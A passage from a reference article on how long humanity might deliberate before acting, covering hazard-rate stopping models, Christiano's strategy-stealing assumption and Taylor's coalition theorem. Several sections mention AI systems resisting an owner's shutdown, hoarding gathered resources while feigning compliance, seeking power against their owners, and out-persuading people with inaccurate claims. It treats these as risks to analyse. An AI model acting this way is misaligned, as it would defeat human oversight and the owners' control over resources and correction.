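On Christiano's figure, a delay of up to 10 million years would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point. On Ord's, the limit would be 50 million years. The loss from cosmic expansion is also negligible beside the risk of a catastrophe during the wait. If that risk is one in six per century, each year of waiting loses about 0.18% of the future in expectation, nine million times Ord's figure for lost galaxies. Even at 0.1% per century, the expected loss is about 50,000 times his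 figure. Anyone deciding how long to deliberate can therefore ignore the expansion of the universe, though not the possibility that rivals will claim territory first.

### When to stop

If waiting improves the answer but risks losing everything, at some point another year of waiting is no longer worth the risk. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) calculates that point for a project deciding when to switch on a superintelligent system. Each year of safety research makes success more likely but also brings a chance that some other catastrophe strikes first. The project should go ahead when the relative yearly gain in its chance of success equals the hazard rate, the yearly risk of such a catastrophe.

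The same reasoning applies to deliberation. Let *Q(T)* be the quality of the answer after *T* years, on a scale where 0 is as bad as extinction and 1 is the best possible. The expected result of stopping at *T* is *Q(T)* multiplied by the chance of surviving that long. Another year adds *Q′*, the yearly improvement, but exposes everything achieved so far to the hazard, an expected loss of *hQ*. The best moment to stop is when the two are equal:

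Q′/Q = h

An invented example, which is this reference's own illustration and not an estimate from the literature, shows how the rule works. Suppose that

Q(T) = 1 − 0.8e^(−0.05T)

People start with an answer worth 0.2, where the best answer is worth 1, and close about 5% of the remaining gap each year. If waiting carries a constant annual risk *h* of losing everything, expected value is highest after *T* = 20 ln(0.8 + 0.04/*h*) years of deliberation.

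| Hazard per year | Stop after | Quality of the answer | Chance of surviving until then | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74 years | 0.98 | 93% | 0.91 |
| 1% | 31 years | 0.83 | 73% | 0.61 |
| 5% | 9 years | 0.50 | 63% | 0.31 |

These are annual hazards, so the first is about 10% per century. With Ord's estimate of one in six per century, the best wait is about 62 years. Even at the highest hazard, waiting nine years does better than acting at once, which would give 0.2. A dangerous world therefore calls for shorter deliberation, but that doesn't mean people should skip it.

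How long people should wait also depends on how quickly they learn. If they closed the gap a hundred times more slowly, as supporters of a 10,000-year reflection might expect, they should stop after about 365 years at a hazard of 0.1% a year. Above 0.2% a year, they should not wait at all, because even the first year's improvement would be worth less than the risk. At 0.1% a century, they should stop after about 7,400 years. Very slow reflection therefore makes sense only in a very safe world, which also supports Ord's ordering.

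The rule also shows why rivals stop waiting at different times. Binder points out that a government may care more about its own survival than about humanity's. If it fears a nuclear attack, it faces a higher hazard than humanity as a whole and will accept a more dangerous AI. In his model, if the AI's risk falls by 10% a year and the background hazard is 0.1% a year, the project should go ahead once the AI's risk is down to about 1%. For a government that faces a hazard of 1% a year, the threshold is about 9%. A published safety technique that lowered the AI's risk from 15% to 5% could therefore lead that government to go ahead when humanity would do better to wait.

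### If a rival wins

The calculation so far assumes that the feared event destroys everything. A rival's victory might not. The rival may share some of the deliberators' values, or let people live well under its own. *Beyond Existential Risk*, a paper from the research group Forethought, argues more generally against dividing possible futures into the extremely good and the comparatively worthless. If a rival's victory would leave a future worth *v*, the only thing at risk each year is the difference between *Q* and *v*, and the rule becomes

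Q′/(Q − v) = h

In the example, this adds 20 ln(1/(1 − *v*)) years to the best stopping time, whatever the hazard. That is about 7 years if the rival's victory would be worth *v* = 0.3, and about 14 if it would be worth 0.5. With a 1% hazard, the deliberators should then wait about 38 or 45 years instead of 31. If the rival's future is worth more than their own present answer, they have no reason to act on that answer early just to beat the rival.

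The adjustment can also shorten the wait. If a rival would create a future as far below extinction as the best future is above it, so that *v* is −1, the best stopping time falls by about 14 years. At a hazard of 5%, the deliberators should then act immediately. How long they should wait therefore depends partly on what they believe about their rivals, and people in a race tend to think the worst of each other. A government convinced that its opponent's victory would be worse than extinction will find almost any delay too long, even if the true hazard is low.

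### The cost to people alive now

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts the deaths that occur during a delay, which the cosmic calculations leave out. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and a superintelligent AI might be able to cure most of what kills them. He asks when the arrival of such an AI would be best for people alive today, leaving future generations aside.

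In Bostrom's simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence and 1,400 if it succeeds. The second figure assumes they keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old forever. Launching at once would lengthen the average life as long as the chance that the AI kills everyone is below 97%. When Bostrom allows for safety research that makes the AI less dangerous over time, some waiting becomes worthwhile, but usually less than ten years. In a more detailed version, he expects research to go fastest once people have the finished system to study. The best plan is then often to develop the system quickly and pause for a few months or years before using it widely.

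The result differs so much from that of *Astronomical Waste* because the hazard differs. With an average of 40 years left to live, a person faces about a 2.5% risk of death each year, fourteen times the yearly hazard implied by Ord's estimate. In the illustration above, that risk would mean stopping after about 17 years. From this point of view, a 10,000-year reflection is worthless, since everyone now alive would die long before it ended.

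Medical advances could make waiting less risky. Bostrom notes that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for a safer AI. A society that first used limited AI to treat ageing could therefore justify deliberating for longer, even if it cared only about its living members.

In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader predicted that people would quote the calculation as a case for acceleration, although it set aside almost all the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that he would not argue that the paper's moral stance was correct, only that it might form part of a more plausible one. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead* (2026), reads the paper as mostly favouring a rush and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.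 Supporters of a long reflection see the omission of future generations as a decisive objection, since those generations are their main reason to reflect. But the people who would have to agree to wait are alive now, and many are old or ill.

### Whether standing still is safe

Another criticism is that a long pause would itself make the world more dangerous. If so, the rule for when to end the pause could not treat the hazard as independent of the pause.

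In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) object to models in which a society that stops developing is perfectly safe. If dangerous technology already exists, stopping leaves people living with it. Growth can lower the risk by bringing technical solutions sooner and making people rich enough to pay for safety. They conclude that the rate of technological growth with the least total risk is typically above zero and may be high. In an earlier version (2024), they also argue that faster growth shortens the time spent at each dangerous level of technology.

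To take an invented example, suppose a society must live through five dangerous technologies, each of which takes 50 years to make safe and poses a risk of 0.2% a year until then. The total risk is 39%. If progress were twice as fast, it would be 22%. If the society stopped at the first technology and never made it safe, the risk would reach 86% after 1,000 years.

The example works because all the dangers are state risks. If each technology carried a 5% chance of disaster when it was introduced, the total risk would be 23% at any speed, and moving faster might raise it by leaving less time to prepare. The argument for growth is therefore strong against a pause that leaves nuclear arsenals and engineered pathogens in place, but much weaker against a delay in giving an AI irreversible power.

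The 2024 paper also concerns an acceleration that affects all sectors equally. A reflection could instead hold back a few dangerous projects while vaccines, energy and defensive technology advanced. Neither Ord nor MacAskill asks for an end to economic growth, and MacAskill's version assumes technology far beyond today's. But safe research can't always be separated from dangerous research. Thorstad's example is asteroid deflection, which Ord thinks could raise the risk because a tool that can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it.

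Thorstad's second doubt about the growth models is that they assume a society divides its resources optimally between consumption and safety. Real countries underspend on global safety because each would prefer the others to pay. In Aschenbrenner's early version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, there are also cases where no amount of spending can prevent an eventual catastrophe, because the danger rises too fast as the economy grows and research yields too little.

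Other critics of the long reflection worry that stagnation would make people's thinking worse. Groups that misunderstand the world lose out in war and commerce, and a society without either might drift into beliefs that are pleasant or fashionable. If the economy stopped growing, one person could gain only at another's expense, and people might use moral arguments to fight for a larger share. Bostrom raises a similar concern about an AI pause that causes a recession. He adds that hardware and algorithms might keep improving during such a pause, so that AI would advance abruptly when it ended. These are good reasons to keep a reflecting society prosperous and exposed to practical tests, but they do not show that it needs an arms race, which a group can win whether or not its moral beliefs are sound.

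The growth argument is weakest when rivals are competing. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's model, observes that fear of being conquered can drive spending on war and dangerous technology no matter how rich a society becomes. Extra money that would lead a single planner to buy more safety may lead two frightened governments to buy more weapons.

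## Letting AI systems gather resources while people deliberate

Premise 3 of the objection is that an actor who waits loses influence to rivals. The main reply is that people can compete without knowing what they ultimately want, because money, computing power and security are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who hasn't decided between funding hospitals and telescopes still does better with a million dollars than with a thousand. If AI systems could gather resources for undecided people as well as they could for a rival with a fixed goal, the rival would gain nothing by skipping deliberation.

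### Pausing and decoupling

Christiano set out this reply in a 2021 essay. He distinguishes competition, which includes making money, building infrastructure, running political campaigns and fighting wars, from deliberation, which includes thinking, learning from one another and resolving disagreements. He worries that competition changes the people who take part in it, pushing them to adopt whichever beliefs spread best and to hand decisions to whatever AI is available first, whether or not they trust its judgement.

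Christiano's example has two rivals, Alice and Bob, who could pause their competition until they have worked out what they want. A truce would not be enough, because they would also have to halt any economic development that might give one of them an advantage later. He doesn't dismiss the idea, but he thinks it is uncertain and distant enough that people probably need a stopgap.

The stopgap is to decouple deliberation from competition, so that Alice and Bob can keep competing without affecting the outcome of their deliberation. People can do this to a limited extent without AI, by competing now and leaving the deliberation for later or for their descendants. But years of competition would change Alice and Bob, so the people who eventually deliberated would be different from the people who had postponed it.

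Aligned AI, meaning AI that tries to do what its users want, could remove most of this difficulty. While Alice thought, her AI would earn money, keep her safe and fight if necessary, and Bob's would do the same for him. Once Alice and Bob knew what they wanted, they would tell their AI systems how to use the resources the systems had gathered. Eventually Alice's own efforts would add so little to her AI's that she could stop competing herself.

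Misaligned AI would have the opposite effect. Alice's best way of winning might be to build AI systems that seek power for themselves, which would eventually compete with her too. The future would then reflect whatever goals the most capable systems happened to have, and her conclusions would make little difference.

Either plan would leave some people worse off. A pause would reduce the value of weapons and AI, so whoever leads in them would lose the most. Decoupling would probably limit some kinds of persuasion, such as buying advertisements, which would hurt people with money to spend on them. It would also stop competition from testing people's beliefs in practice, so Christiano suggests keeping some safe forms of competition, such as states competing to be good places to live.

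When readers asked how long people would have, Christiano said he had pictured ten years or more, perhaps up to a generation, but that this might not be realistic. His best single guess, which he did not think very likely, was that some people would take years or decades to decide, while others quickly made agreements that kept the slow ones from falling far behind. So even on his account, decoupling needs some coordination, though much less than a pause does.

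### The proof behind the name

Decoupling works only if undecided people can keep up with rivals who have already decided. Christiano calls this condition the strategy-stealing assumption. It holds that any strategy a rival with fixed goals can use has an equally effective counterpart for gaining flexible influence, meaning resources and power that their holder can later decide how to use.

The name comes from a proof by the mathematician John Nash about the board game Hex, which Bodwin and Grossman (2019), in *Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive*, give in a few lines. Two players take turns colouring hexagons, and each tries to connect a different pair of opposite sides. Exactly one of them must succeed, so there are no draws. Nash showed that the first player can always win:

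1. Suppose instead that the second player had a strategy that always won.
2. The first player could colour any hexagon, then pretend to be the second player and follow that strategy.
3. The extra hexagon can only help. If the strategy later calls for it, the player already has it and colours another one.
4. Both players would then win, which is impossible. The second player therefore has no such strategy, and because there are no draws, the first player must have one.

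The first player in this proof borrows a strategy that the opponent could have used, rather than watching the opponent and copying the moves. The proof does not identify a winning move. Bodwin and Grossman proved that finding one is "PSPACE-hard" for a broad class of games that includes Hex. A fast general method for finding one could therefore also quickly solve every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. People who deliberate would have a similar problem. They could know that a plan as good as their rival's exists without being able to find it, so they would need AI that is as good at planning as the rival's.

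### Taylor's result on coalitions

Hex has two players who move in turn, whereas many parties compete for resources at once. For that case Christiano relies on a result by Jessica Taylor, in *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. In a unit-sum game, each of *n* players chooses an action, and the players then divide a fixed total. If *X* is some fact about the world that nobody knows yet, player *i* receives a share

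s_i(X, A_1, …, A_n) ≥ 0, and all the shares add up to 1.

The game is symmetric if a player's share doesn't depend on who the player is, so two players who swap actions also swap shares. A coalition is a group of players who choose their actions together, possibly at random.

Taylor proved that a coalition with at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players, where *k* is a whole number above 1, can secure at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the total on average. It can do this whatever *X* turns out to be, provided it knows the other side's policy. In the proof, the large coalition splits into *k* − 1 groups, each the size of the opposing side, and each group independently follows the opponents' policy. By symmetry, all *k* groups expect the same share, so the opponents get no more than 1/*k* and the large coalition gets the rest.

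Christiano applies this to a world in which humans control 99% of resources and an unaligned AI, one with goals its makers did not intend, controls 1%. The humans form 99 coalitions, each with 1% of the resources, and each coalition gains influence as effectively as the AI does. Each of these 100 equal competitors then expects 1% of the eventual influence, so humans as a whole expect to keep their 99%. They can decide afterwards what to do with it.

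The guarantee is weaker for a smaller majority. Against a rival with 30%, a coalition with 70% can form only two groups of the rival's size, which secures two thirds of the total. With 60% it can form only one, which secures half. A reader of Taylor's post showed that in some games a coalition can't do better than this. In one, five people each choose red or blue. Everyone who chose the more popular colour pays a dollar, and those who chose the other share the money. Two allies who choose different colours always end up with more money than the other three. If the payoffs are converted into shares of a fixed total, the three can get at most half, although they are 60% of the players.

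A minority has no guarantee. In another of Taylor's games, everyone names a number from 1 to 1,000, and those who named the most popular number share the prize. A majority can agree on a number at random, and the others, who can only guess it, get on average no more than a thousandth of the prize. This is one reason a majority can copy a minority but not the reverse. Another, from Christiano, is that people can gain influence by preferring to work with those who share their values, and this works better the more such people there are. A group with 99% of the world's resources can copy a group with 1% by dividing into small groups, but the smaller group cannot make itself 99 times larger.

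Letting AI systems gather resources while people deliberate protects humanity as a whole against a few dissenters or a small number of rogue AI systems, but it does not protect one cautious company or country with a tenth of the world's computing power against rivals who hold the rest.

The result is also an average. If one competitor ends up taking everything, an expected share of 99% means a 1% chance of ending up with nothing. That is about equal to the existential risk over five and a half years under Ord's estimate of one in six per century, and it adds to the other dangers of waiting.

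### The conditions

The argument needs several things to be true of the world:

- *Symmetry.* The same plan, carried out from the same position, brings the same gain whoever carries it out. The parties also compete for a fixed total, which would not hold if they could destroy part of it.
- *Copyable strategies.* Humans can find and carry out plans as good as the rival's. Taylor points out that the best action depends on where one stands, so a literal copy may be useless. If a rival builds solar farms in its desert, people who own a coastline need the reasoning that led to the solar farms. She admits that it isn't obvious how to extract this from another agent's behaviour.
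- *A majority of resources.* The deliberators hold well over half, and ideally enough to form many groups of the rival's size.
- *AI that works equally well for any goal.* If every sufficiently capable AI wanted to make paperclips, building one would be an excellent plan for someone who wants paperclips and a terrible one for everybody else. To test this condition, one can imagine giving copies of the same system to people with very different values, and asking whether some of them would gain more than others.

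A small group can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse, and might learn its plans in advance. This is less of a problem than it first appears, because the 99 coalitions act independently and do not need a common secret plan. Each is the size of the rival, so it should be able to keep secrets about as well as the rival can. Christiano expects the humans' AI to search for good plans in the same way that its rivals do, rather than watch and imitate them, which would leave it a step behind.

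Small departures from these conditions add up over time. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing*, a blog essay, compares humanity to a hedge fund that has accidentally given a tenth of its money to a competitor. The fund can keep 90% of the total by splitting its remaining money into nine smaller funds that each invest as the competitor does. But if the competitor triples its money each year while the fund only doubles its own, the fund's share falls below half in the sixth year.

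The same arithmetic shows how long a group that starts with 99% could deliberate while its rival grows faster. The growth rates below are illustrations, not forecasts.

| Yearly growth, deliberators and rival | Share after 10 years | After 50 years | After 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 10% and 11% | 99% | 98% | 52% |
| 10% and 20% | 98% | 56% | Almost nothing |
| 100% and 200% | 63% | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |

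The longer the deliberation, the more exactly the strategy-stealing assumption has to hold. In an economy like the one in the third row, a ten-year deliberation could survive a rival that grows twice as fast. If the deliberation lasted thousands of years, even a one-percentage-point gap in growth rates would make it fail unless the deliberators closed the gap or stopped the rival.

### Why it is a default and not a theorem

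Taylor's theorem applies to symmetric games, and nobody has shown that the world is a symmetric game. Christiano gives informal reasons for treating it as roughly symmetric. The long-run future depends on what is physically possible and on how much influence each set of preferences has. He argues that people today can do little to change what is possible, apart from causing extinction, so they mostly affect how influence is distributed. Much influence comes from owning things, and plans for acquiring things are easy to copy. For example, an aligned AI can run the same business as an unaligned one and direct the profits elsewhere.

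Other kinds of influence are harder to copy. Christiano imagines a parliament with obscure rules that happen to favour one set of values. People with other values cannot use the same manoeuvres, though together they might be able to set up a different parliament. He concludes that the assumption isn't strictly true but is a good enough approximation to act on while people study the ways it could fail. He lists eleven, including threats that only a reckless party would make.

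*Disentangling Perspectives On Strategy-Stealing in AI Safety* (2021) argues that Taylor's theorems do little to support such a general claim, partly because they assume the coalition knows its opponents' policies. It still describes the idea as useful for thinking about competition. One reader who reviewed Christiano's essay thought his list of failures was a persuasive case against his own conclusion.

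The critics are right that the theorem alone does not establish the conclusion. But it does mean that anyone who claims that deliberation must lose has to identify a particular advantage that the rival has and the deliberators cannot match, because being undecided is not in itself a competitive disadvantage. Christiano also notes that a large majority can simply stop a minority from doing something harmful.

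### What the plan requires

This plan first requires AI systems that can act for people who have not made up their minds. "Gather resources" is an incomplete instruction, since some resources suit some goals better than others. In an earlier post, *Pursuing convergent instrumental subgoals on the user's behalf doesn't always require good priors*, Taylor imagines that the sun will turn either green or blue in ten years, that nobody knows which, and that each solar panel absorbs only one colour. If 60% of the panels people buy absorb green, an AI with an undecided owner should spend 60% of its panel budget on green-absorbing panels and 40% on blue-absorbing ones.

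Suppose people buy 100,000 panels altogether, 60,000 of them green-absorbing, and this owner can afford 1,000. If the owner buys 600 green-absorbing panels and 400 of the other kind, they will have 1% of the world's solar power whichever colour the sun turns. Buying only green-absorbing panels would yield about 1.7% if the sun turns green and nothing otherwise. An owner with firm beliefs could do better by betting on them, but an undecided owner can keep the same share either way by matching the market. The AI needs to know what everyone else is buying, but not what its owner will eventually believe. Taylor extends the method to other open questions, such as how much the distant future matters and which parts of the universe are worth settling.

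The AI would also have to leave its owner in control. Christiano's version of the instruction is roughly to make money and then ensure that the owner still controls the company and its profits. *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing Than Terminal Goals* goes further and proposes building an AI with no final goals. It would pursue only subgoals that are useful for many purposes, avoid interfering with other agents' plans, and make its own behaviour easy for them to predict and check. This would suit an undecided owner well, but the plan depends on such a considerate system keeping pace with a ruthless one, and it is unclear whether it could.

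While people deliberate, their AI systems must keep them alive and shield them from the effects of the competition, including food shortages, war and attempts to manipulate them. A rival that could change what they want would not need to take their resources, because their own AI would use those resources as the rival wished. But people also learn by talking to one another, and Christiano doubts that anyone can completely separate such learning from manipulation.

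Finally, the AI must hand over what it has gathered, and it might not. The essay that makes the hedge-fund comparison likens this risk to investing in a Ponzi scheme, which looks like any other fund until the investor asks for the money back. Owners could test their AI by withdrawing part of the resources every year, though an AI that intended to keep them might comply until it could safely refuse. If the deliberation outlasts the people who began it, the AI also needs a rule for whose instructions to follow. And when the deliberation ends, some of the wealth must still be available for whatever people have chosen, such as hospitals, rather than tied up in factories that can only make missiles.

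## Where holding resources in reserve fails

Letting AI systems gather resources for undecided people works only if those people lose nothing by being undecided. One of the eleven failures Christiano lists concerns bargaining between parties with different values. Another is that much of humanity's influence might be exerted through simulations of civilisations like ours, though he sees no particular reason why this would favour a rival.

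The remaining failures mostly have one of four causes. AI may serve some goals better than others. A rival may kill or persuade the people who are deliberating. Those people may not want to put everything they have into competing. A rival's values may also help it grow. Each cause would leave different signs, which people running a slow process could watch for.

### AI that serves simple goals better

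Christiano considers misalignment the most important failure. If developers can build capable AI but cannot make it do what its users want, undecided people have no AI of their own to match the rival's. One reader of his essay pointed out that if developers deployed AI they had failed to align, unaligned systems would probably end up with most of the resources, not 1%. Humans could plausibly hold 99% only if they had already solved most of the alignment problem.

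Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, worries about a subtler version, in which an AI is obedient but works better for some goals than for others. Suppose it is much better at raising a company's profits than at making a town pleasant to live in, because profits are easier to measure. People who care mainly about profits then gain more from it than people who care about the town, and gradually end up with a larger share of resources.

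Hubinger hopes that researchers can separate a system's skill at pursuing goals from the goals themselves, and check that the skill doesn't favor some goals over others. Another researcher doubted that the two can be separated so cleanly. He also asked why users couldn't tell the AI to limit its pursuit of the goals it understands until it understands the others. That might protect an owner who has several goals, but a rival who only wants what is easy to measure has no reason to hold back.

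Undecided owners are partly protected from AI's bias toward measurable goals, because they mostly want money and security, which are fairly easy to measure. But they also need to stay in control and think clearly, which are much harder to measure. The bias would also matter once deliberation ended, if AI that had been good at making money proved bad at using it to achieve what people had chosen.

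Companies and governments can have a similar bias. If large organisations work best when they pursue short-term measures such as quarterly sales, society may drift towards whatever improves those measures. Christiano is less concerned about this, because he thinks institutions are still much less able than people to pursue their own ends.

A sign of this failure would be that each new generation of AI improves sales and click rates much faster than it improves things that people value but cannot easily measure. If that pattern persists, people who are still undecided about their values should expect to fall behind.

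### Deferring to owners who make mistakes

An AI that gathers resources for somebody else must defer to that person. The cryptographer Wei Dai, who debated the plan with Christiano at length, argues that this deference makes the AI uncompetitive, because people may fail to see the value of a strategic location, a good reputation or a technology that takes years to develop. An AI that defers to such mistakes will lose to one that plans for itself. Dai compares the owner to a person playing chess against a superhuman program. The player can see that the program is getting the better position, but can only respond by handing every move to another program that plays to win.

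Christiano replies that the owner can let the AI choose the moves. The owner asks for influence to use later, and the AI can use all the information a rival's AI has about which resources are worth having. If the owner would agree, on seeing the reasons, that the rival is buying more useful things, the AI should buy them too. The AI follows what the owner would want after reflection, even if the owner says something different at the time.

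This is a good answer to the chess example, but it creates another difficulty. One reader asked what would happen if an owner tried to switch off an AI that judged the owner would, on reflection, want it to keep running. The AI might resist. Christiano accepted that an AI's willingness to be corrected would depend on its owner's considered preferences, and suggested that people might want to require AIs to accept correction in all cases as a safeguard. That would bring back some of the disadvantage Dai had identified. An AI that acts on a prediction of its owner's considered judgement is also doing a little one-step extrapolation, and somebody has to check the prediction.

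The disadvantage of having an AI defer to its owner should be visible in practice. If owners who let their AI act freely keep outgrowing owners who insist on approving its plans, Dai is right about the size of the problem.

### People as a point of attack

People need food, clean air and a tolerable climate, but an AI that only wants paperclips does not. It could release an engineered plague or wreck the ecosystems that people depend on, and they could not do the same to it. Christiano notes that machines might instead be more vulnerable than people, since they need power stations and chip factories. But an AI that does whatever a particular person wants has the additional weakness of needing that person alive to learn what they want. As a last resort, people could go into cold storage until it was safe to revive them. He thinks this would work but will almost certainly not be necessary.

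A surprise attack would be harder to deal with. One reader imagined a duel between two equally fast cowboys, one of whom plans to copy the other's strategy. The winning strategy is to shoot first, so the one who plans to copy it is dead before he can. The reserve plan calls for an equally good strategy, which need not be a copy. But if a group with 1% of the resources can hide and then destroy everyone else in a single attack, the majority may have no equally good strategy, because it does not know whom to strike.

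The danger depends on whether attack is cheaper than defence. If the cost of making engineered pathogens falls faster than the cost of detecting and treating them, the people deliberating become less safe, however quickly their resources grow.

A rival could also try to change the deliberators' minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments, with 6,923 participants, on how well AI persuades people. In the first three, participants rated a UK policy position on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, world championship debaters and professional canvassers. Some of these persuaders could win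 bonuses of £1,000.

In the first two experiments, the AI moved opinion by an average of 13.9 points compared with a non-political control conversation. In the third, the canvassers moved it by 6.9 points, 5.9 fewer than the AI they competed against. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to humans, depending on the group. The debaters did better after practising against the AI with a coaching tool, but they were still less persuasive than the AI unless the researchers also restricted it to human speed and message length.

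| Persuader | Average words per message | Average delay | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Championship debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 6.0 |
| Championship debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 second | 0 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it supplies. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants largely could not tell them apart. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, those who had talked to canvassers gave 6.6 pence more and those who had talked to an AI gave 21.3 pence more.

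Most of these effects wore off. Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 participants from the first three experiments a median of ten months later. The AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, statistically indistinguishable from zero. They found no lasting effect on donations. The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers about ordinary policies, and their deeper values might have been harder to change.

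Because the effect of persuasion fades, a slow process could easily defend against it by requiring several months between the last round of argument and a binding vote. Without that gap, a rival who persuades people just before the vote benefits from nearly the whole effect. The gap would help less if the rival kept talking to people for years, and nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. Another defence would be to restrict AI to human speed and message length, but this would also slow down the AI mediators and advisers that were supposed to shorten the deliberation.

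A rival would not need a large AI system to try persuasion. A study described in AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* tested 19 models on more than 700 political issues with over 76,000 participants. According to the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), the researchers could tune very small, widely available models to be as persuasive as the largest commercial ones.

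The deliberators' own AI could use the same techniques to argue back. Christiano worries more that some values may be inherently easier to spread. A simple ideology, such as making the universe as complex as possible, might win more converts than a subtle one, and people with subtle values could not copy that advantage. Researchers could test for this by having the same AI argue both sides of a question and seeing whether it moves people further in one direction.

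Even a small imbalance would matter over a long wait. Suppose that each year a rival permanently won over the owners of half a percent of the deliberators' remaining resources. If resources did not otherwise change hands, the deliberators' share would fall from 99% to 94% after ten years, 60% after a century and less than 1% after 1,000 years.

Values also change from one generation to the next. A 16th-century noble with very specific wishes for the future had little chance of getting later generations to carry them out. Christiano worries about this kind of change roughly a tenth as much as other kinds, because his own values came from the same process and later generations may be wiser. He is more wary of unprecedented changes, such as those that genetic engineering might bring.

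### Spending and scruples

People want other things besides influence over the distant future. Suppose a rival with 1% of the world's resources devotes all of it to gaining such influence, while everyone else devotes only a tenth of theirs. The rival then accounts for about 9% of the total effort and can expect about 9% of the influence. Christiano treats this as a one-off advantage, and notes that a majority might recover some of the loss by taxing people who save.

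But the gap keeps widening if people go on spending part of their returns. Suppose everyone's investments return 5% a year. The rival reinvests everything, while the deliberators spend a fifth of their returns, so their resources grow by only 4%. If the rival started with 1% of all resources, it would hold 1.1% after ten years and about 2.6% after 100. It would pass half after about 480 years and hold 99% after 1,000. If it started with 9%, it would pass half after about 240 years.

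Whether this small gap in growth rates matters depends on the length of the wait. A 20% tax on the rival's returns would close the gap, provided the majority noticed it in time and could still collect the tax. Anyone running a long deliberation should therefore compare growth rates regularly.

Scruples can put an agent at a competitive disadvantage, just as spending can. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives several examples in his July 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*. A paperclip-making AI may be willing to lie, cheat and steal when its opponents are not. The most effective strategy might involve exploitation or tyranny. An agent that never stops to consider the suffering it causes can move faster than one that does, even if it would be horrified on reflection. Liberal societies have done well in competition so far, but Carlsmith warns that a century of evidence covers very few of the possible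 political systems.

Christiano adds that some rivals may not care whether the world survives, and could use productive technologies that others consider too dangerous. He doubts this matters much, because causing extinction deliberately seems much easier than causing it by accident. Dai replies that some people do want extinction, for example to end all suffering, and Christiano agrees that anyone who wants an empty universe has an advantage.

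Future technology could increase that advantage. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk mentions vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space that would spread and destroy everything it reached. If people could trigger it, even a tiny group could destroy everything unless others could police it everywhere.

### Rivals that want only growth

Many destructive races are bad for everyone in them. Two countries building up weapons would both rather spend less, so they have a reason to reach an agreement. Carlsmith is more worried about rivals that value the race itself. His example is a "locust-like" value system, whose holders want to grow and consume resources as fast as possible and have no further use for them.

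Suppose a locust-like rival reaches a new galaxy, and burning all of it would let the rival travel to the next one 1% faster. People would not want to lose the galaxy, and an AI that wanted paperclips would need the material, so the two could agree to slow down. The locust-like rival would refuse, because burning the galaxy is what it wants. It would also enjoy building weapons, so an offer to disarm together would not tempt it.

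Milder versions of these values could have an advantage too. People who want future AI systems to share their values have to check each new generation, while a rival that doesn't mind how its successors turn out can skip those checks. Carlsmith thinks there may be constant pressure toward such values, because agents that value power and growth for their own sake tend to gain more of both. One sign of this would be an actor that puts nearly all its gains into expansion and turns down deals that would benefit both sides.

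His remedy is to prevent such rivals from arising or keep them from becoming powerful. That might mean banning the creation of AI with these values, or limiting military build-up, reproduction, technological progress and the settlement of space. He finds these measures frightening. They would require extraordinary foresight, because new competitors could emerge inside the system meant to control them, and the controlling authority might become totalitarian or end learning and growth. He still concludes that the best futures would probably need much of this control. The reserve plan was supposed to make it unnecessary to halt competition, but people would have to restrict competition anyway to guard against this kind of rival.

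The danger is less pressing for several reasons. Carlsmith acknowledges that he can choose whichever values would beat good ones, and that real competition may never produce such values. The commenter who raised vacuum decay thinks there is about an 80% chance that defence will be easier than attack in space, and estimates that doing nothing about such rivals would lose roughly 20% of the future's value. Carlsmith, however, is surprised that people are so confident about space warfare. Finally, burning a galaxy for a 1% gain in speed helps only a rival that is crossing space, so it would be less of a threat to a deliberation that ended within decades.

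### Whether competition favours familiar values

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in a keynote in December 2025 that competition might preserve much of what people value, because it produced human values. Plankton compete intensely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet no single species has taken over. When one species spreads, others benefit from specialising against it, which reduces its advantage.

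Millidge explains cooperation in a similar way. A group that works together can beat individuals who fight alone, so evolution favoured affection, which helps allies stay together, and anger, which leads people to punish cheats. Cultures later developed these drives into ideas such as justice and honour. He thinks a large population of competing AI systems might develop something similar, and might even cooperate better than people do, because AI systems could share their thoughts directly and remember who had cheated.

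This depends on the systems having roughly equal power, opportunities for mutual gain, good communication and repeated dealings with one another. Their computing power would also need to be limited, since an agent that could work out the best time to betray a partner would have no use for a general rule against betrayal. Millidge recognises that AI might not meet these conditions. One system could become much more powerful than the others, or several could merge into one.

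Readers of the talk objected that cooperating for advantage is different from friendship, because such partners will turn on each other as soon as they benefit from doing so. Another objection was that AI systems might cooperate without including people. One reader noted that companies have reputations and keep agreements, but a world containing only companies would be a dead one. Millidge replied that competition can produce good values but does not always do so, and he agreed that the resulting cooperation might leave humans out.

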